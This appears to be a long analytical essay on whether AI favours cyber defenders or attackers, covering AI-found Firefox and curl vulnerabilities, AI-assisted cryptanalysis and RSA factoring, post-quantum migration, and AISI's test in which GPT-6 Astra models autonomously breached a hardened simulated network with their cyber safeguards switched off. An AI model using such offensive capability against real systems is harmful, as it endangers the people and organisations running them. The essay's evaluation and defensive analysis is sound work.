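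The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the 271 flaws that Mozilla announced in April. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means ordinary behavior, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. Including fixes for flaws found by other methods, the team shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to this work.

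Better models were part of the reason, and so was a way to filter out false alarms. Earlier trials with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had raised too many to be practical on a large scale. The team's newer system has the model write and run a test for each suspected flaw, and discards those it cannot reproduce.

A high rating does not mean that an attacker could take over the browser. Firefox has several layers of protection, so attackers generally have to combine flaws to get through, and Mozilla does not usually check whether each flaw would work in a real attack. The number of entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities can also mislead. The Next Web notes that the advisory for the April release had only 41 because Mozilla had grouped many flaws together. Mozilla has since started publishing these flaws separately, which makes recent totals look larger. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026)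 warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that such counts are not a reliable measure of security.

Mozilla bases its optimism on closing the gap between the flaws that machines can find and those that only patient experts can. The discovery model shows why this gap matters. Suppose machines can find 90 of 100 flaws, the maker has removed all 90, and each side has enough expert time to find 2 of the remaining 10. The attacker can then expect 1.6 zero-days, and more automatic searching by the maker won't reduce that number. If machines learn to find the last 10, the maker can remove those too, and the attacker's patience no longer gives it an advantage.

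Mozilla reports that it has found no category of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview cannot. It has also seen no flaw from the model that an elite human researcher could not have found. A model that uncovered entirely new kinds of flaws would increase the number left to fix, but Mozilla does not expect this because people designed Firefox in separate parts that people can understand.

The argument is sound within its limits, but Firefox does not yet look close to running out of undiscovered flaws. One model found twelve times as many as the model before it, so a defender whose current tool stops finding flaws cannot conclude that few are left. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all the hidden flaws. Firefox 159, released in October, fixed 167 more, dozens of which Mozilla found with OpenAI's tools, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança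 descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). In November OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Mozilla rated them high severity, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports. Some flaws may appear in both counts.

These numbers do not prove that many flaws remain, because the models kept improving and developers kept adding code. Rescorla had a similar problem, since the rate of discovery depends on how hard people search as well as on how many flaws are left. It would be better to compare two independent searches of the same code, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and catching again. If one search finds 50 flaws, another finds 40, and 20 are on both lists, the total is probably about 100 (50 × 40 / 20). But two similar AI models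 would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

The Firefox team can also remove flaws without finding them one by one. Outside researchers had reported in recent years several ways to escape one of the browser's protective layers through the same kind of weakness. Mozilla changed the design to block that route. When the team later read the logs of its AI searches, it saw many attempts to use this route, all of which failed. Such a change reduces N by removing even flaws that nobody has discovered.

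In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Bruce Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, but only if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. In the extended formula, this means f has to be high. A reader reasonably objected to the word "zero-days" in the title, since nobody has shown that attackers knew about these flaws.

Firefox probably meets this condition better than most software. Mozilla updates the browser regularly and moved to a faster release schedule in September. Even so, one of Schneier's readers wrote that they had updated Firefox on their phone only because of his post. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) also reports that an open-weight model could exploit Firefox flaws whose fixes Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Rescorla described a similar danger,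 in which attackers learn where to look from the fix.

### What happened with curl

The same model found far less in curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Apple has included curl in every version of macOS since 2001, and thousands of Windows applications use it. In *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (May 2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stresses that Mythos found only one vulnerability and calls the publicity around the model an "amazingly successful marketing stunt".

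The scan produced five findings, fewer than Stenberg's team had expected. After a few hours of checking, the team confirmed one low-severity vulnerability, according to ThreatCluster's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. Three of the others were false alarms about documented behavior, and the last was a bug with no effect on security.

One explanation is that curl was already close to saturation. It is much smaller than a browser, and researchers using AI had been sending the project many good reports. If so, the disappointing scan would be good news for defenders and fit the model.

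Later releases make that explanation hard to accept. Version 8.22.0 fixed nine vulnerabilities, and Stenberg (2026) then announced 22 more fixes for the release of October 14. The team brought that release forward because of one serious flaw, with a severity rating that only two others had received since 2021. curl had fixed 215 vulnerabilities in almost 30 years up to version 8.22.0, so the October release added about a tenth to the total. Some of these flaws may have come from code added after the Mythos scan, but most probably did not. A nearly empty report from one strong model was therefore poor evidence that few flaws remained.

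Checking reports also takes time from people who could be fixing flaws. Stenberg recounts that curl's maintainers spent days working through 45 findings from another AI scan and confirmed five vulnerabilities. Of the rest, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described. The Firefox team's own system filters out most such reports before a developer sees them.

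The curl maintainers were so worn out that they stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg thinks this may have been the project's best decision in a long while. He wrote that reports had been taking up all the team's attention and that the break let them work on the rest of the program again. He expected more duplicates than usual among the reports that had piled up by the time the project reopened. Duplicates would suggest that different people now find the same flaws, which is good for defenders in the discovery model, but they also take up the maintainers' time. Stenberg saw no real slowdown in reports to other projects' security teams.

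After curl's developers fix a flaw, they often cannot remove it from the machines that already have it. Stenberg described a meeting with a large American power infrastructure company whose scanner had found an old copy of the curl library in a Windows system folder. The copy had several publicly known vulnerabilities, and the company asked him to update it. He had to refuse because another application had installed it, and only that application's maker could safely replace it. He advised the company to find out which program was using it.

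## Cryptography, where defense is cheaper than attack

Software makers have to find their flaws before they can remove them, but someone who encrypts a message doesn't have to find anything first. Encryption scrambles data so that only people with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Choosing a slightly longer key adds very little work for the user but makes the attacker's work enormously harder. When users and attackers both get faster computers, users can switch to longer keys and end up further ahead of attackers. That makes encryption the strongest case for the claim that defenders can keep pace.

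### What one more bit buys

The simplest attack on a cipher is to try every key. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each added bit doubles the search. If attackers become a thousand times faster, the user needs only about 10 more bits to cancel the gain, because 2^10 is 1,024.

DES, the US government's standard cipher from 1977, had a 56-bit key. AES, which replaced it in 2001, has a key of at least 128 bits. The 72 extra bits double the number of possible keys 72 times, which multiplies it by about 5 × 10^21. A machine that could try every DES key in one second would need about 150 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. If attackers' machines doubled in speed every year, they would need 72 years to bring that search down to one second.

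This takes users very little extra work. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that AES repeats its scrambling step 10, 12 or 14 times depending on the key size. Moving from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit key takes the user about 40 percent more work and makes an exhaustive search take 2^128 times as long.

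Attackers can also look for a faster method than trying every key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, with 7 rounds instead of 10, by a factor of 200 to 800. The improved attack is still far from practical, since it needs 2^89 operations and the attacker must get the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages. Even a speedup of that size against the full cipher would reduce its security by less than 10 bits.

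### Why RSA needs longer keys

With AES, both sides need the same secret key. Two strangers on the internet don't share one, so they use public-key cryptography, in which each person publishes one key and keeps a related one private. The same methods produce digital signatures, which show that a message or program came from its supposed author. In RSA, the best-known method, the public key contains the product N of two large prime numbers. Anyone who can factor N can work out the private key.

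Factoring is much easier than trying every possible factor. With the best public method, the number field sieve, the work grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The formula contains the cube root of ln N rather than ln N itself, so the attacker's work grows less than exponentially with key length, and each added bit multiplies it by less than the one before. Lengthening a key from 2,048 to 3,072 bits doubles the work only about 22 times. To cancel a thousandfold gain by attackers, a 2,048-bit RSA key needs about 440 more bits, while an AES key needs 10. Those 440 bits make private-key operations roughly 80 percent slower. The tradeoff still favors the defender, but by less than it does with AES.

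AI agents helped set new factoring records in September 2026. The previous record, 829 bits, dated from 2020 and took about 2,700 core-years of computing, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits with its Devin agent. An RSA key of that length gives about as much protection as a 74-bit key for a cipher like AES, by the estimate in *New RSA number factored*. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude, as Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The second run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (years of work by one graphics chip), according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

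The agents adapted existing free software to run on graphics chips and used machines that would otherwise have been idle. They discovered no new mathematics, so the formula still gives a rough idea of how hard longer keys would be to break.

| RSA key | Work compared with 896 bits | GPU-years at the rate of Weis's run |
|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 |
| 1,024 bits | 30 times | 900 |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion times | 1 trillion |
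| 3,072 bits | 130 million billion times | 4 billion billion |

Weis said that many organizations with large numbers of graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. This is consistent with the table, in which 10,000 chips would need about a month. At 2,048 bits, ten million chips would need 100,000 years.

These records come from numbers that a company published as a factoring challenge. The challenge lets everyone see how far attackers have come while the keys in use are still much longer. US standards ruled out 1,024-bit keys for government use more than a decade ago, partly because researchers had factored a 768-bit number in 2009 and could estimate how much harder 1,024 bits would be. Public scrutiny works well against this kind of steady progress, even when AI speeds it up.

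### The dispute over strong encryption

In the 1990s the US government tried to limit who could have strong encryption. Officials feared that criminals and foreign governments would use it too, because the encryption that protects a bank also protects a drug dealer from a wiretap. The law treated strong encryption software as a munition. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) recounts that federal investigators pursued the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years after his encryption program PGP spread overseas. Another programmer, Phil Karn, could export a book of encryption code but needed a license to send the same code on a floppy disk.

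Companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys, which are 65,536 times quicker to search than DES keys. In 1993 the Clinton administration also proposed key escrow. Its Clipper chip would encrypt phone calls strongly, but government agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key to use with a warrant. Critics objected that anyone who stole or misused the stored keys could decrypt calls without searching for a key, however long it was. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the escrow and still use the encryption. Few people bought the chip, and the government dropped it.

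The government eased its export rules in 2000. The controls had not kept strong encryption from foreigners, who could write it themselves or download it. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the short "export-grade" keys created to comply with the controls, and that attackers could exploit this against users whose browsers supported much stronger ones.

The dispute is evidence for open access to tools used mainly for protection. It is weaker evidence for opening a tool that finds flaws equally well for a product's maker and for a thief. It also shows defenders keeping pace by only one measure, the number of messages that attackers read by breaking the cipher. Total losses from cybercrime rose over the following decades because thieves could steal data before it was encrypted or after it was decrypted.

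### DES and SHA-1

Defenders had cheap remedies for DES and SHA-1 long before they finished replacing those algorithms. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day. Two decades later, US officials were still telling Congress that such a search took thousands of computers and months. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

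That machine could have tried every DES key in about nine days and every 40-bit export key in about 12 seconds. The remedy, a longer key, was well known, but the US government did not withdraw DES as a standard until 2005, 28 years after Diffie and Hellman's warning.

SHA-1 is a hash function. It has no key and computes a short fingerprint of a file. A digital signature is computed from the fingerprint, so an attacker who can make two files with the same fingerprint can move a signature from a harmless file to a harmful one. SHA-1's fingerprint is 160 bits long, so finding such a pair by chance takes about 2^80 attempts. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu published a method that needed about 2^69, roughly 2,000 times fewer.

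Researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, were the first to announce an actual pair, in February 2017, twelve years after the warning. Google's Chrome browser had stopped accepting website certificates signed with SHA-1 only about a month earlier. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set the end of 2030, 25 years after the warning, as the final date for government use of SHA-1.

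Nobody is known to have attacked web users through SHA-1, so defenders arguably kept pace. They could move slowly because the attack stayed expensive for over a decade. They were less fortunate with MD5, an older hash function for which Wang and colleagues had produced pairs of inputs with the same hash in 2004. Eight years later, researchers discovered that the spyware Flame carried a forged Microsoft signature that relied on MD5. If AI shortens the time between a published weakness and a practical attack, a replacement as slow as SHA-1's may come too late, as MD5's did.

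### A weakness found before anyone relied on the algorithm

NIST runs public competitions to find such weaknesses early. Designers submit algorithms, and other cryptographers spend years trying to break them. According to *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), researchers at Leiden University helped design one candidate, a signature scheme called HAWK, which had survived two rounds of review over two years.

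Mythos Preview then found a serious weakness in HAWK in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The Anthropic researcher who worked with it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. The attack roughly halved HAWK's strength in bits. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the result on July 28. HAWK stopped being a candidate the next day, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026).

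Ten more bits do not make up for a loss like this. The designers would have had to double the size of the keys, and HAWK's main attraction was being more compact and efficient than its rivals.

HAWK's failure did no harm because scrutiny exposed it before anyone had deployed the scheme. The competition had worked the same way for SIKE, an earlier candidate that researchers broke completely in an hour on a laptop. NIST had also seen where HAWK might be weak, and in May it wanted a fuller understanding of the scheme's "relatively novel security assumptions" (*Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026). *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate attack that would be far more damaging if four unproven mathematical assumptions hold.

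The AI's attack was also ordinary, which is less comforting. Green writes that it needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools that cryptographers already had. If experts missed it in two years of review, other algorithms that only people have reviewed may contain similar weaknesses. A standards agency can easily afford to spend $100,000 searching a candidate algorithm for weaknesses before deployment, but it is too late to do that for algorithms that billions of people already use.

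### A surprise in cryptography already in use

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in anyone's code. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said the public faces no immediate threat.

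Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to replace their cryptography faster, citing recent discoveries by AI companies. It did not name the affected algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) thinks they are probably 256-bit elliptic curves. These are another basis for public-key cryptography, popular because their keys are short and yet the best public attack takes about 2^128 steps. They secure most web connections that have not yet moved to newer algorithms. Valsorda noticed that the NSA told operators to look for these curves in their systems but still allowed RSA and a larger curve as stopgaps.

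Ryan Hurst is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), because earlier NSA guidance already preferred the same stopgaps, so the list might look the same without any new attack. Other evidence favors Valsorda's reading. Bruce Schneier, quoted by int08h, wrote that a reliable source had told him of a break in P-256, one of the most widely used of these curves. He cautioned that cryptographers call an algorithm broken well before an attack becomes practical. According to *Prince* (Constantin, 2026), Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA is affected too.

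Whichever algorithms turn out to be weak, calculations based on key length could not have prevented this, because they always assume the best known attack. Nobody has proved that factoring, or the equivalent problem for elliptic curves, is hard. Cryptography Engineering had warned of this in July. Symmetric ciphers such as AES are deliberately messy, whereas public-key methods need a neat mathematical structure with a hidden way to reverse the calculation. Cryptographers have found only a handful of suitable structures, and too few people have studied them to be certain that no better attacks exist.

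Cryptographers proposed elliptic curves in 1985, so the public had four decades to examine them. As with curl, a search that finds no flaws is evidence only that searchers of that ability can't find any.

An unexpected mathematical discovery also shifts the burden from attackers to defenders. As long as an algorithm is secure, defenders can double an attacker's work with almost no extra effort, but a single discovery that breaks it can force millions of organizations to replace their systems.

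### Moving to quantum-resistant algorithms

A replacement for RSA and elliptic curves was already under way because a large enough quantum computer could break both. Nobody has built one, but NIST approved its first quantum-resistant standards in 2024. The main ones are ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Anthropic and OpenAI report that the weaknesses they found do not affect these standards.

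AI has tested the lattices as well. In November, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems much faster than earlier methods when the keys are enormous. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm is no practical threat. It would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest standard keys. Anthropic nonetheless has less long-term confidence in lattices of this type, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). CIRG wants the migration to continue, but recommends combining two algorithms based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. It also recommends building systems in which operators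 can replace an algorithm quickly.

Until December, governments were planning for the next decade. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), NIST's final transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026), deprecates RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size after 2030. US agencies have a deadline of 2031 (Coker, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, 2026). *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic, 2026) surveys 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators repeatedly choose earlier dates.

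Some companies now intend to move much faster. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Chrome plans to stop trusting P-256 keys from the authorities that vouch for websites on March 15, 2027. Apple, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others joined a statement urging everyone to adopt the new algorithms "as soon as possible" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). These companies control their software and can update it remotely, but Hurst points out that the NSA's audience includes people who may have to keep military equipment running for decades.

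Progress also differs between key agreement and signatures, the two jobs of public-key cryptography. Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, describes products already shipping with quantum-resistant key agreement while signatures lag. A browser and a website can start using ML-KEM as soon as both support it. Signatures are harder because, as Valsorda explains, a system is safe only once it no longer trusts any vulnerable key.

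Key agreement is the more urgent of the two because attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The NSA warns that adversaries are already doing this. The cryptographer Michele Mosca gave a simple test for the danger. Suppose data must stay secret for x years, migration takes y years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in z years. Some data will be exposed while it still matters if

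x + y > z

For example, suppose a clinic needs to keep each file secret for 20 years, its migration takes 5 years, and the attack becomes practical in 10. Someone who copies an encrypted file today could read it for the last 10 of those 20 years. A file sent just before the migration ends would be exposed for 15 years.

Migration protects only what people send afterwards. Installing a patch late still stops further break-ins, but people cannot recall a message that someone else has already copied. Even the weak form of the claim fails for recorded traffic, because a defender who eventually catches up does not undo the loss.

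### Sound mathematics in faulty software

Attackers often don't need to break the mathematics, because programmers make mistakes when they turn an algorithm into code. In 2012 researchers collected about 11 million public RSA keys from the internet and factored more than 16,000 of them in an hour and a half, using $5 of rented computing. Devices had generated those keys with too little randomness. Twenty-nine of them were 2,048 bits long, and factoring a properly generated key of that length would take about a trillion GPU-years. Anthropic says Mythos Preview has also found implementation flaws in several major cryptographic libraries.

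Formal verification can remove many such mistakes. A programmer writes an exact specification of what the code should do and a proof that the code always does it, and a small program checks every step of the proof. If the specification rules out a kind of flaw, the code has no flaws of that kind, so an attacker gains nothing by searching harder for them. In the discovery model, N is zero for those flaws from the start, which gives defenders an advantage close to the one encryption gives.

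Formal verification has been too much work for most software. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers verified in 2009. It had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took some 20 person-years. At that rate, a program of 20 million lines, roughly the scale of a browser, would need about 46,000 person-years. Firefox and Chrome therefore use verified code only for some small, critical parts, including parts of their cryptography.

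AI could change this because a proof is hard to write but easy for a computer to check. The checker rejects a wrong proof whoever wrote it, so nobody has to trust the model. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* notes that AI's progress in mathematics has coincided with the rise of machine-checkable proofs, especially in the language Lean. If AI made proofs take a thousand times less work, the browser in the example would need 46 person-years, which a large company could manage. Automatic checking would also save scarce expert time. Mythos Preview found its improved attack on weakened AES in a week, but without an automatic check, two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

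People still have to decide what to prove. Cryptography Engineering warns that a machine-checked proof depends heavily on the theorem's wording, which experts often have to check. This is manageable for a cipher, because its specification is short and thousands of products share it. A browser or a hospital's billing system does many loosely defined things, and its makers change it every month. They would have to write down what "secure" means for each feature and keep the proofs up to date. AI can draft specifications too, but proving that software meets a wrong specification gives false confidence.

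In 2017 researchers found a serious attack on the protocol that secures most Wi-Fi networks, even though others had proved its key exchange secure. The proofs were correct, but they did not cover the moment when a device installs its key. Proofs about programs also usually assume that the hardware behaves as its manual describes. In 2018 researchers showed that most modern processors could leak secrets in ways that no such proof had accounted for.

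Verified software also faces the same delays as any patch in reaching the machines that need it. Organizations that still run a ten-year-old copy of curl will not soon replace it with a verified one. Even a perfect proof can't stop an employee from paying a fake invoice, because the payment program is working as specified.

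## Why attackers and defenders gain unequally from the same AI

Encryption favors the defender even when the attacker has the faster computer. Most security work doesn't give defenders this built-in advantage, so how much each side gains from the same AI model depends on its task. A senior official at Britain's cybersecurity agency thinks that AI helps attackers more for now, whereas Premise 2 is that AI helps defense at least as much as offense.

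### Clear signals and costly mistakes

In September 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *One does not simply defend agentically* by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture. The title refers to agentic AI, which pursues a goal over many steps without waiting for instructions at each one. Chismon begins with a maxim he credits to the computer security researcher Halvar Flake: attackers' problems are all technical, while defenders' are all political.

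An exploit either works or doesn't, and the attacker usually finds out at once. Automated tools handle such unambiguous signals well, as Chismon argues in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). An AI agent can try one variation after another until one succeeds. Developers can also train models on these tasks automatically, because a program can check the result. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* adds that computer security is already digital, so developers can easily generate training data through experiments or by having models play against themselves.

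Defensive work often gives no clear signal of whether it succeeded. If a company adds a firewall rule and then has a quiet month, the rule may have kept an intruder out, nobody may have tried to get in, or somebody may have got in unnoticed. An AI agent can't learn much from that month, and neither can the person who has to decide whether to trust the agent.

Mistakes also hurt defenders more than attackers. A failed attack usually does the attacker no harm, but defenders work on the live systems they are trying to protect. Chismon's examples are a patch that takes down staff's remote access and a firewall rule that breaks part of the business. A similar accident happened without AI agents in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew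 the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

These two differences can outweigh a large difference in skill. Suppose an attacking agent succeeds in only 5 percent of its attempts but loses nothing when it fails. In 50 independent attempts, it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A defending agent that gets 95 percent of its changes right and causes an outage with the other 5 percent has the same 92 percent chance of causing at least one outage in 50 changes. To reduce that chance to 8 percent, it would have to cause an outage in only about one of every 600 changes.

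Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, so defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". Much of their delay comes from non-technical problems that a better model doesn't solve. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) repeats some of the NCSC's examples: finding the money to replace an old server, agreeing on a time to install patches, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is certain what it might break.

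The argument is most convincing for people who run networks, and less so for people who make software. Firefox's developers get a clear signal because their AI system has to reproduce each suspected flaw with a test, and they can try out a fix before any user depends on it. Attackers don't always get a clear signal. An intruder can't easily tell whether a security team is quietly watching, and defenders can plant decoy machines and passwords so that an apparent success reveals the intruder.

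When Chismon wrote, attack figures did not yet support his view. Martin reports that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. In February, according to NCC Group's *International AI Safety Report* (2026), the security firm was seeing criminals use AI for social engineering (tricking people) but found little evidence of AI carrying out attacks. This counts against any claim that attackers have already gained far more than defenders, but it is a weaker guide to the future, since criminals may also be slow to adopt new tools.

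Another possible reason is that attackers had already automated much of their work. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) gives the example of WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself to between 3 and 16 million computers in 2017. Lohn's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) also points out that attacks already happen at great speed and on the scale of the whole internet. Lohn expects AI to let each of many simultaneous attacks adapt independently to what it finds.

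### When an AI agent can defend on its own

Chismon wants defenders to use AI. His post gives them five criteria for judging how risky a task is to automate: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies these criteria to two invented cases.

| Criterion | Cutting one office laptop off the network | Patching a hospital's patient records system |
|---|---|---|
| Reach: how many systems the action affects | One | Every computer that opens a record |
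| Impact: what happens if the action is wrong | One person can't work | Staff can't see patients' records |
| Criticality: how much depends on the system | Little | Patients' safety |
| Predictability: how well staff can foresee the effects | Well | Poorly, because many other programs use it |
| Reversibility: how easily staff can undo the action | In minutes | Perhaps only after hours of work |

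An agent could reasonably cut off the laptop without asking first and tell someone afterwards, but the patch needs a person's approval and probably a trial on a copy of the system. Chismon recommends starting with tasks that carry even less risk than cutting off the laptop, such as having AI summarize threat reports for human analysts. He acknowledges that nobody has yet made autonomous defensive action safe enough to rely on.

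Organizations that follow these criteria will automate the defense of their most important systems last. Attackers have no reason to wait and may well target those systems first.

Engineers can make more tasks safe to automate. Lohn recommends funding "live patching", which changes a program while it runs, because many delays come from having to restart machines. He also wants AI developers, who mostly compete to show off new abilities, to reward reliability more and originality less so that defense gains more. Defenders have huge numbers of simple tasks, such as adjusting settings and reading alerts, that they must do without errors, whereas attackers can tolerate errors but need new ideas.

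### What defenders have that intruders lack

Lohn's longer study, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, is the most systematic attempt to test premise 2. He drew on earlier writing to collect nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict. He then considered how AI might change each one and identified 44 likely effects. These effects don't all favor the same side, and he concludes that no single answer covers the whole field. But several favor defenders in ways that Chismon's argument leaves out.

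Software makers can give an AI model their program's source code (its human-readable text), design documents and years of bug reports, while an outsider attacking a closed program has to work out what it does from the finished product. This advantage will probably shrink, since Lohn expects AI to speed up that work. Makers of open-source programs such as curl don't have the advantage, because anyone can read their code, and neither do companies that merely buy software.

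Those companies know their own networks, or could. A bank can tell its AI which machines it owns, who normally logs in to them, and when. An intruder has to discover this by exploring the network, which creates activity the bank can see. Many organizations lack this advantage because their records are poor, like the power company that didn't know which program had installed its old copy of curl. Lohn expects AI to help defenders understand what is on their networks, which may give them that advantage.

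Defenders also decide how the network works. They can slow down suspicious connections, lock an account after several wrong passwords, or require a person's approval before anyone deletes or encrypts important files. An employee who deletes a few such files a year will hardly notice the extra step, but it is a bigger obstacle for a ransomware gang trying to encrypt 50,000 files before morning. These limits work especially well against attackers who use AI, since much of what they gain from it is speed.

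Computing power can favor defenders in a similar way. Lohn notes that defenders can run powerful models on large servers, while an attacker inside the network may have to use a smaller model, or send out very little data, to avoid setting off an alert. Security companies also have enormous records of past attacks on their customers. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative article, these records are a key advantage for training defensive models. They also partly make up for the lack of clear signals at any one company.

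Finally, an intruder usually has to complete many steps, and defenders can notice any of them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company. If defenders had a 10 percent chance of catching the intruder at each step, independently of the others, the intruder would have about a 3 percent chance of completing all 32 unnoticed (0.9^32). The common saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once therefore doesn't fit an attack like this, once the intruder is inside the network.

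That advantage is easily lost, though. If AI makes the intruder harder to notice, so that defenders have only a 5 percent chance of detection at each step, the chance of getting through unnoticed rises from 3 percent to 19 percent. The intruder also benefits if attempts take little effort to repeat. Twenty independent attempts, each with the original 3 percent chance, would give it about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because defenders learn what to look for from each one they catch. Detection also helps only if somebody acts on the alert in time.

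### The test on a hardened network

Lohn wrote in 2025 that the balance would shift most toward offense if AI became good at finding new vulnerabilities or new ways to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes models doing this against a well-built network.

Zero Energy is the simulated network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no weak route planted for models to find, so they had to find their own way in.

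| OpenAI model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts on a small, weakly defended network. AISI can't say exactly how much harder the new network, Zero Energy, is. But it had expected Zero Energy to challenge models for some time, and models solved it the first time it was used for a test. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its test networks before. AISI says the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out a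 novel attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but nobody was watching for an intruder or trying to stop one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test therefore shows nothing about whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access once a security team responded, or do real damage on a live network. The test leaves out several of the advantages Lohn lists, including the many chances to catch an intruder.

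Companies take about a dozen days to detect and eject an intruder, according to the Mandiant figure that Healey and Jain cite. Judging by the running times, a company that slow would have to act nearly 20 times faster to interrupt a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run. But the models had no security team to hide from, and an agent that makes no effort to avoid detection might set off alarms within the first hour.

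Other features of the test made the attack easier than it would be in practice. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing the test does not show how much more the models could do.

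Even with a perfect setup, the test could not have settled premise 2, because only the attacker had AI. Human experts secured the network, and no model checked it for weaknesses beforehand. In a fairer comparison, one copy of GPT-6.2 Astra would harden the network on a budget of a few hundred dollars, and a second copy would then attack it, once with an AI defender running and once without. The testers would also have to count how often the defender interrupted legitimate work.

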